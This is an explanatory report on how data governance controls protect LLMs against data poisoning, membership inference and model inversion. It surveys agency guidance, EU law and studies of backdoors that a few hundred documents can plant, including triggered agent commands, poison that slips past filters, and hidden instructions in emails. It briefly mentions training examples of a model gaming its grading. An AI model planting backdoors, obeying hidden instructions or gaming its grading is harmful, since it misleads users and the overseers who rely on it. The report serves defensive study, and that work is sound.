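# How well data governance controls protect LLMs against data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference

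## Which attacks are at issue, and what is a data governance control?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its predictions better fit an enormous body of text. Anyone who can add text to this training data can therefore change what the model does. Models also retain some of their training text, so people who question the finished model can sometimes recover passages that its developer meant to keep private. Data governance controls are measures that developers apply to the data itself to guard against both dangers.

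### Where an LLM's data come from

Training begins with pretraining, a long run over text from web pages, code repositories and public datasets. Before this run, developers remove duplicates and low-quality text (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Data Security in Large Language Models*). There is too much text for people to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. It adds that usually no single party controls all of this text. Many large datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, and a page can change between the time someone compiles the list and the time someone downloads the page.

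Developers then fine-tune the LLM on smaller, more carefully chosen data. Often, people write example answers to sample questions, and the LLM trains on those. Other people then compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the LLM towards answers that the separate model scores highly. A company that adopts a finished LLM can fine-tune it again on its own documents.

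Many systems keep changing after release because their owners train them on new data and user feedback. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Attackers also tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by sending it millions of emails. Vassilev and colleagues note that in these incidents the attackers prepared their material after release and relied on the next update to train the system on it.

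A company might build an assistant to answer its customers by downloading a model that another firm pretrained and fine-tuning it on three sources: web pages about its trade, contractors' answers to typical questions, and several years of customer emails. Every few months it repeats the fine-tuning with new emails. Anyone can write a web page, but web pages contain little private information. The contractors are a small group whom the company knows by name. The emails are the hardest source to handle because they are full of names, addresses and complaints, and anyone can send one.

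### Four attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, documents the model reads while in use, or only the prompts they type.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, change its answers on one subject, or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and later to the model's input. At the company, the poisoned data could come from a web publisher, a dishonest contractor or a customer with an email account. Whoever pretrained the model could also have poisoned it, and further training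 may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and only needs to query the model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that sample or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say whether the record was in the sample. The simplest strategy uses the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a record badly. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record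 was in it. The harm from a correct answer depends on the dataset. Nobody is harmed if an outsider learns that a company trained on a public web page, but proof that someone's email was in a file of complaints about a medical product reveals something about that person's health.

An attacker who lacks the record and wants its contents will try model inversion or training-data extraction. Researchers define these two terms differently. Carlini and colleagues use "extraction" only for recovering individual training examples and "inversion" for recovering aggregate details about a class, such as the typical face behind one label in a face-recognition system. In work on LLMs, model inversion has come to mean reconstructing private data or attributes from a model's outputs or internal signals, and some authors apply it to extraction as well. A stranger who types the opening of a typical complaint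 and gets back a real customer's phone number has extracted training data. A stranger who knows a customer's name and town, and uses the assistant's replies to work out which illness she wrote about, has carried out model inversion in the broad sense. Extraction often includes membership inference as a step, in which the attacker has the model generate a lot of text and then tests which passages come from the training set.

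Adversarial prompts target a trained model through its input rather than its training data. The attacker may be a user who words a request to get around the model's restrictions, or a third party who hides instructions in a document the model will read. These attacks succeed largely because an LLM receives data and instructions through the same channel. At the company, a customer's email could contain hidden instructions for the assistant that drafts the reply. That email may also poison a model if the company later trains on it.

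Poisoning attacks the integrity of data, while membership inference, inversion and extraction attack its confidentiality. A control that protects one rarely protects the other. A digital signature on the email archive shows that nobody has altered it since the company signed it, but a model can memorise a signed email as easily as an unsigned one. Redaction can remove every phone number from the archive and leave a planted trigger in place. Sometimes the two aims conflict. To trace a poisoned email to its sender, the company must keep the sender's identity, which a privacy officer would like to delete. Restricting who may open the archive is a partial exception, since it stops an unauthorised employee from both reading and changing it. But it doesn't stop a customer from sending in a poisoned email or a user from questioning the assistant to learn what the archive contains.

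### What counts as a control, and when it acts

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines data governance broadly, as the decision rights, accountability structures, policies, standards and processes that ensure the quality, privacy, security, ethical use and lawfulness of data. A narrower unit, the data governance control, is more useful against the attacks described here. It is a rule, record or technical step that determines which data enter training, in what form, who may handle them and how to remove them. A ban on contractors pasting in text from the web and a log of where each page came from are both controls in this sense. A filter that blocks rude replies is not, because it acts on the model's behaviour and leaves the data unchanged.

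Darapaneni and colleagues observe that conventional governance assumes data sits in fixed records, each with an owner, a location and a deletion date. A trained model doesn't fit this assumption, because its answers are influenced by many records without being copies of any one of them. If a company deletes an email from its archive, a model already trained on that email keeps whatever it learned from it. It therefore matters a good deal when a control acts.

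| Moment | Controls open to the company | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| At collection | Choosing sources; collecting less; recording provenance (where data came from and what anyone did to them); checking downloads against a published hash, a short fingerprint of a file | Poisoning, though collecting less also limits leaks |
| Before training | Filtering out suspect text; removing duplicates; redacting personal details; signing the dataset; limiting who can open it | Poisoning and leaks, mostly through separate steps |
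| During training | Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the result; keeping sensitive data in a separate model | Mostly leaks |
| After training | Limiting who can query the model and how much detail it returns; tracing bad records; retraining without them; unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used | Both, but only once the data have had their effect |

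Other schemes divide the stages differently. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, uses six stages from planning to operation. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) also starts before any data arrive, with objectives and named owners. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) places provenance records under training, while the table above places them under collection. These differences matter little. A provenance record has to begin when the data come in, and it is mostly useful after something has gone wrong.

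### How to tell whether a control works

For poisoning, the basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If the company puts a suspected trigger into 200 test questions and the planted behaviour appears in 150 answers, the rate is 75%. To interpret that figure, the company also needs the rate without the control and the rate on questions without the trigger, since a model may sometimes produce the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the attack.

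Filters and other detectors have a true positive rate, the share of targets they flag, and a false positive rate, the share of everything else they wrongly flag. Suppose that 100 of the company's 100,000 web pages are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The company throws away 999 good pages, and ten poisoned ones still go into training. Whether ten are enough depends on the attack, so even with a good detection rate, the company still needs to train the model and measure the attack success rate.

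Researchers evaluate membership inference with the same two rates, but from the attacker's side, so the "targets" are now the true members of the training set. Most attacks give each record a score and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. A looser threshold catches more members but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

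AUC and plain accuracy are averages, so they can make an attack look less or more dangerous than it is. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks, one that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a danger to anyone. In the other direction, the simple loss attack they ran on an image classifier was correct 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, yet it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two attacks on image models with nearly equal AUCs of about 0.81, one of which fails at low false positive rates. Many researchers therefore now report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, often 0.1%.

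Even that can flatter an attack if members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for precision, the share of the attacker's positive guesses that are right:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of members among the people the attacker tests, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, a tenth of whom appear in the company's training emails, and an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack flags 500 members and 90 others, a precision of about 85%. If only 1% of the people on the list are members, it flags 50 members and 99 others, so most of the people it flags are not members. Jebreel and colleagues, whose review covers classifiers and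 not LLMs, require a precision of at least 95% before they count an inference as reliable. An attack that falls short of this demanding standard can still expose some members.

Studies of extraction usually report the extraction rate, the share of tested training passages that the model reproduces. Testers often plant canaries, which are made-up, easily recognised strings, in the training data and check whether the model outputs them. The rate depends on how much of a passage the tester supplies as a prompt and on whether near copies count, so figures from different studies are seldom directly comparable. A membership test also cannot replace an extraction test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between the success of the two attacks on models they had pretrained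 themselves.

All of these numbers need to be weighed against any loss of ordinary performance. The company could defeat every attack on its emails by not training on them, but its assistant would then know less about its customers' problems. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting protection and performance together. If one control protects better than another but reduces accuracy, which is the better choice depends on what the model is used for.

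Test results for a control also depend on whether the attacker adapts to it. A filter that removes garbled text will work well against garbled poison, but an attacker who knows about the filter can write fluent poison instead. Tests against a fixed set of old attacks miss this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against adversarial prompts and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences reported near-zero attack success. Data controls have a similar record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) examined five privacy defences for image classifiers and found that none effectively protected the most vulnerable records once the attacks took the defence into account.

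It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the control, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone reveals how it works. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break the defences they propose, but concede that this is slow and that many skip it. A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has yet devised. Differential privacy provides such a proof against membership inference, though its settings determine how much protection it guarantees. Most other controls have only been tested by experiment, so a low attack success rate is more convincing the harder the testers tried to break the control.

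## Which controls do agencies, standards and laws recommend?

Most official advice on protecting training data is voluntary, and very little of it includes test results. The most comprehensive guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA published in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies wrote it mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but its ten practices would suit almost any organisation that trains or adapts a model.

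### The ten practices in the joint agency guidance

The table groups the practices by the threat they mainly address and keeps the agencies' numbering.

| Threat | Practices | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned or altered training data | 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance; 2. check integrity with hashes; 3. sign datasets and every revision | Show where data came from and reveal later changes |
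| Theft of, or tampering with, stored data | 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure; 5. classify data and control access; 6. encrypt; 7. use certified storage; 9. wipe drives before reuse or disposal | Keep outsiders and unauthorised staff away from the files |
| Leaks through the trained model | 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Limit what the model can reveal about a person |
| All of these | 10. Repeat risk assessments | Find gaps as threats change |

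To counter poisoning, the agencies recommend a provenance database where people can add entries but nobody can alter old ones unnoticed. Whoever changes the data signs the new version. The developer verifies the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database. At the company with the customer assistant, these controls would expose an employee who quietly edited the email archive, but not a customer who sent in a poisoned email.

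Half of the practices protect files. These matter because a thief who can copy the email archive doesn't need to attack the model, but they don't limit what the model reveals. The agencies add one rule for the model, which is that its output should generally have the same classification as its input data. If the company treats customer emails as confidential, it would also have to treat replies from a model trained on them as confidential, which is a problem if the model is an assistant that talks to other customers.

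Only the eighth practice directly limits what a model learns about individuals. It covers differential privacy, masking (replacing sensitive values with realistic false ones) and decentralised learning (training on several local datasets without pooling them). The agencies mention membership inference only under differential privacy, where they acknowledge a trade-off with accuracy. They list five measures against poisoning and model inversion, but only one, anonymising the data, is aimed at inversion. They also recommend deduplication to keep the model accurate on new inputs, without mentioning leaks.

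For poisoning, the agencies supplement the ten practices with more specific measures: anomaly detection (looking for statistically unusual examples), hash checks on downloads, safeguards around snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, and enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. Their monitoring advice is less convincing. They suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably reflect ordinary drift in its inputs, while abrupt changes point to an attacker. Monitoring for abrupt changes might catch an attack that damages the model's general performance, but it would miss a dormant backdoor.

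The agencies acknowledge that filtering has limits. Text crawled from the open web has no trusted curators to spot malicious edits and no original versions to compare against. They suggest trusting an item only when it appears on many independent sites, and they advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists. They say it is impractical to prescribe precise methods for removing malicious text at web scale, and describe the work as "a best-effort endeavor".

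The company could stop collecting web pages for fine-tuning, but the model it downloaded was almost certainly trained on billions of them. The agencies recommend asking the model's supplier to certify that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this and still have missed poisoned data. The agencies would also like suppliers to provide test results for their filters, which would be more informative. The agencies publish no test results for their own ten practices. Their figures for web datasets describe how cheaply and how widely an attacker could poison them.

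### How other recommendations compare

Four other documents cover many of the same topics. One is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, gives ten preventive measures in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, matches each control to the risks it addresses. The fourth is *The Importance of AI Data Governance in Large Language Models*, an academic review by Pahune, Akhtar and colleagues (2025).

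OWASP, Google, and Pahune and colleagues all favour tracking data and checking its quality or integrity, as the agencies do. OWASP recommends keeping a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, vetting data vendors, and saving old versions of each dataset so that changes can be detected. Google wants developers to track all data, code and models, restrict internal access to them, and make tampering detectable. Pahune and colleagues value lineage records because auditors can use them to trace a fault to its cause.

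Google states most clearly which risk each control addresses. It lists inventories, access limits, integrity checks and the removal of bad training data as controls for data poisoning. For the disclosure of sensitive data, it lists privacy-enhancing technologies, which reduce or disguise personal data. The only controls it lists for both are general measures, such as adversarial testing and incident response, which it applies to every risk.

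Google also separates the controls that a model's creator can apply from those open to a company that only uses the model. It assigns cleaning training data and applying privacy technologies to that data to the creator. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model falls between the two, because it can clean its own fine-tuning data, such as emails, but not the text that somebody else used for pretraining.

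The documents conflict over federated learning, a form of decentralised training in which each participant trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. The agencies recommend it for privacy. OWASP confusingly mentions it among adversarial techniques for testing a model's robustness and reducing the effect of disturbed data. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as the setting for most model poisoning attacks, because a compromised participant can send the server a malicious update. They add that determined attackers can get around many rules for excluding such updates. So federated learning may keep the company's emails on its own machines while letting a dishonest partner poison the shared model.

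OWASP's advice to put user-supplied information in a searchable database instead of training on it has a similar limitation. The company could then delete a bad email without retraining anything, but the measure doesn't stop such emails from getting into the database. The assistant still reads the email whenever a search retrieves it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a single poisoned document in such a database served several of an attacker's aims.

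Vassilev and colleagues are the most cautious of the five. They call targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, notoriously hard to defend against, and they cite a proof that no defence can always stop attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. They report that cleaning the data works better against backdoors when the poison is a fairly large share of the dataset than when it is small and well hidden. Most of the backdoor defences in their survey are designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, so good results there are weak evidence that they would protect an LLM. They advise treating a model of uncertain origin as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its output can do.

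Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The agencies suggest training several models and combining their predictions, as do Vassilev and colleagues. In one version, a fixed rule assigns each training example to exactly one model, and the models vote on the answer. An attacker who adds *k* examples can then influence at most *k* models. If five models would otherwise agree, two poisoned examples cannot overturn the majority, though three might. To withstand 40 poisoned emails, the company would need at least 81 models that would otherwise all agree. Voting also works better for choosing between fixed labels than for generating free text, and Vassilev and colleagues describe applying such methods to very large models as a continuing challenge.

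Pahune and colleagues are far more confident, crediting data governance with preventing model inversion, inference and poisoning attacks in a table on its scope. They mention encryption as part of the mechanism but give no measurements there to support the claim. Encryption cannot stop attacks that work by querying the model. The review's definition of governance is also so broad, covering bias, hallucination and legal compliance, that researchers could test the individual controls but would struggle to test the overall claim.

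These sources offer little measured evidence of how well the controls work. OWASP and Google give none for the measures they list. Vassilev and colleagues cite many experiments, some of which found that controls failed. For example, two well-known ways of finding poisoned examples did not work against a stealthier backdoor attack on malware classifiers. They also warn that studies in this field routinely use different assumptions and methods, which makes their results hard to compare. A control's appearance on several lists shows that experts consider it sensible, but it doesn't independently confirm that the control works, especially as the lists draw on one another.

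### Revisions in 2026

OWASP (2026) replaced its list of the top ten risks for LLM applications on 3 August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security company's summary, disclosure of sensitive information stayed in second place, while data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth, and that category now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. In a September announcement, OWASP (2026) said it had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. This is better evidence about risks than a vote alone, but it doesn't measure how well controls work. Incident records may also understate poisoning, because undetected backdoors aren't reported.

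In March, OWASP (2026) also published a separate guide to data security for generative AI, covering data from training sets to prompts and outputs. A twelve-part companion series is meant to turn the guide into practical steps, and its second part deals with data classification, governance and lifecycle management.

NIST's project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is more concrete than its taxonomy and adapts the institute's general catalogue of security controls to AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". One planned overlay would cover organisations that adapt and use an LLM, as the company does. As of 20 October 2026, the overlays were still in development and still drew on the 2025 edition of the taxonomy. The draft outline that NIST (2026) released in January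 covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, and not LLMs.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these controls compulsory, but its main articles on data and security apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A model that answers customers' questions would not normally count as high-risk, but the same model normally would if a company used it to rank job applicants.

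Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that involve training a model to manage their training, validation and test data properly. This includes accounting for the data's collection and origin, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and possible biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article is mainly about quality and fairness and does not mention attackers. A provider could fully document its sources and cleaning steps and still have a few hundred poisoned documents in the dataset.

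Article 15, which addresses attacks, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The provider chooses the measures, and the article sets no maximum attack success rate. Testing is still needed to determine whether a particular filter is suitable.

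The Act as adopted set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the dates to the availability of technical standards, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers therefore need to check the Act's current consolidated text for the date that applies to them. Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include most LLMs, began on 2 August 2025. These makers must publish a summary of their training content, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also carry out adversarial testing and secure the model. The company can learn from the summary roughly what a downloaded model trained on, but not whether any particular page was poisoned.

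Another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so whether it covers a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model qualifies only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

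The Board comes closer than the AI Act to asking for proof that controls work. It tells authorities to look at how the developer chose its sources, reduced or disguised personal data, trained the model and restricted its output. It also tells them to consider how well the model has withstood tests, including membership inference, model inversion and attempts to make it repeat its training data. A company that had redacted its emails could cite the redaction as relevant evidence, but it would still need to show what an attacker could recover afterwards. If authorities find unlawful processing, their remedies include ordering the developer to erase the dataset or even the model. Yet the Board gives no number for "insignificant", so a developer whose model reveals one customer's address in 10,000 attempts would still need a legal judgement about whether that rate is low enough.

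## Can filters remove enough poisoned examples before training?

A filter protects a model only if fewer poisoned documents get past it than the attack needs. A few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in an LLM, even when the training set contains hundreds of billions of tokens. In tests, filters have caught nearly all crude poison, but they do much worse on poison that reads like ordinary text. Even a small miss rate can let through enough documents for the attack to work.

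### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. On that view, larger models are safer because they train on more text, and 0.1% of that text soon becomes more than anyone could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

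The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The team measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. A rise of 50 means visibly garbled output, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

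Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The company with the customer assistant therefore can't rely on the size of its email archive to dilute the poisoned emails an attacker gets into it.

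These behaviours were easy to teach. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder behaviour, in which an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use tools, runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears. With 2,500 poisoned documents in its pretraining data, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of the test prompts. With 200 times as much poison the figure was 20%, and a different trigger, a family of ordinary-looking file paths, raised it to about 93%. The number of documents an attacker needs thus depends on the behaviour and the trigger, and 250 is the figure for an easy case.

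### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

The NSA and its partner agencies advise outnumbering poisoned examples with clean data, but only if the poisoned examples are few. One method they suggest is data augmentation (making small variations of existing examples).

The pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues met the agencies' condition, since the poisoned documents were few and made up a tiny share of the text, but the extra clean data didn't protect the larger models. The team also trained its two smallest model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which also had little effect on the attack. Augmentation has the further drawback that a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will make variations of those too.

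Clean data helped somewhat when it came after the poison. In a separate experiment, the team trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They then continued training on clean text alone, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline varied across the three poisoning mixtures they tried, and they drew no general rule from so few cases. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase of higher-quality text, which might have a similar effect, but Hu and colleagues note that the effect of such a phase on poisoning is unknown. The backdoors in their own models survived full clean fine-tuning.

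Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

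The likely explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so training can link German to either of them. The task is the more prominent feature, and training links the behaviour to that. Since ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, nothing shows. Clean lists rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

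L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

L measures how strongly the behaviour appears after the trigger, from 0 to 1. P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to about 0.76, while adding unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

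The experimental results match the formula on this last point. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. In another test, they used examples of a model gaming the way its work was marked, each with a prompt asking it to do so. Mixing in similar clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but when maths problems were mixed in instead, the rate was 6.0%. All of the language models were small, and the researchers tested only fine-tuning, so the effect may be rarer in large training runs. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious batch alone, sees nothing wrong and then adds the batch to similar clean data could create the backdoor that the test was meant to find.

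Adding clean data does defeat some attacks. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker failed to plant a general backdoor when they controlled less than about 5% of the preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use in fine-tuning. But a developer who doesn't know which attack is under way cannot tell whether more clean data will weaken it, strengthen it or have no effect.

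### What an imperfect filter achieves

Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set and a filter catches a share r of them. The attacker must then plant, on average,

250 / (1 − r)

documents. That is 2,500 if the filter catches 90%, 25,000 if it catches 99% and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Each extra "nine" makes the attack ten times as laborious, which may well deter someone who writes poison by hand, but less so someone who generates it automatically. The formula also treats r as fixed, when in practice an attacker who writes fluent poison to get past a filter for garbled text may still need only 250 documents.

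Ordinary data preparation already removes a lot of planted text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comment sections, and the software that extracts text from pages captured 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on length and repetition, a language check and a quality classifier then removed all but 5.5% of the pages that carried them. Multiplied together, these figures give a planted comment a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set from a randomly chosen page. An attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

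Only 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments survived the pipeline, but only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments did. The pipeline discarded most pages with comments and barely distinguished between poisoned and ordinary ones. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and tested only one pipeline, the public one behind the Dolma 3 dataset. Sites that block automated comments would make the attack harder, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

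False positives limit how strict a filter can be. If a developer has a billion documents, of which 2,500 are poisoned, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would remove 2,250 poisoned documents and about 10 million good ones. Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents would be poisoned, and the 250 poisoned documents it missed would be enough for the attack. People couldn't check the flagged documents by hand to recover the good ones, because at one minute each this would take one full-time reader more than 80 years. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 440,000.

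Losing 1% of a web corpus is tolerable when data preparation already discards far more. The same rate would matter more to the company, which has a few thousand contractor answers and paid for each one. But unlike the developer of a large model, the company can afford to have people read every answer.

### How the main filters work

The simplest filter counts words and flags examples containing any that are far more frequent in the suspect dataset than in a trusted one. An invented trigger word stands out because it hardly ever appears in ordinary text, but a trigger made of common words may escape detection.

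Perplexity filters use a language model to score how improbable each example's text is, then remove the examples with the highest perplexity. They are suited to catching poisoned examples that contain random characters or a trigger inserted into an unrelated sentence.

Other filters work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An anomaly detector treats each list as a point in a space with many dimensions and looks for points in unusual positions. Isolation Forest divides the space at random and flags points that become separated from the rest after few divisions. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the points vary most and flags those furthest along it. Activation clustering sorts the points into groups and looks for a group that seems to be poisoned. All these methods assume that poisoned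 examples lie apart from clean ones or form a group of their own.

An LLM judge reads each example and flags any that look suspicious. Unlike a word count, it can recognise a harmful instruction however the attacker phrases it. Its success depends partly on its prompt, since a judge told the attacker's goal can look for hints that a general safety check would miss. Judging a billion documents this way also takes far more compute than counting their words.

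Paraphrasing avoids having to decide which examples to remove. Another model rewrites every example in new words, which is meant to keep the meaning but destroy any hidden signal. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text. Random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, word-for-word repetition in 1.0%, and a trigger string attached to harmful answers in 6.7%. False claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the claims a text makes. Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against attacks that depend on exact wording, but a weak one against attacks that depend on the text's meaning.

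### Subtle poison in fine-tuning data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested all of these approaches, except perplexity filtering, against poison with no obvious trigger or message. They gave a "teacher" model a hidden instruction to feel positively about a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher answered about 52,000 everyday prompts from a public dataset as concisely as it could. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns linked to the target, or in which an LLM judge detected the slightest favour towards it. They fine-tuned other "student" models on the remaining answers, which looked short and dull, and asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country.

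In an initial check on a standard backdoor dataset with a made-up trigger word, the word-frequency filter and the LLM judge both caught 100% of the poisoned examples. The false positive rate was 0% for the filter and 6% for the judge. In a second check, on a reconstruction of a known attack that hid messages in the wording of harmless answers, a judge that had the attackers' codebook removed all 1,035 of the attack's examples and flagged no clean ones.

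On the new poison, neither the word-frequency filter nor the judge flagged more than 6% of the examples for any target. The same filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they did little better than chance. Giving the judge more information hardly helped. An "oracle" version, which was given the target, the method and the model that generated the data, still passed at least 94% of the poisoned examples.

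The table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model used as one of the students, named the target as its favourite after training on filtered data. Students trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random tenth of the data, for comparison | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference data | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% |
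| Word frequency, clean copy of the same dataset as reference | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| LLM judge without knowledge of the attack | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% |
| LLM judge with full knowledge of the attack | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

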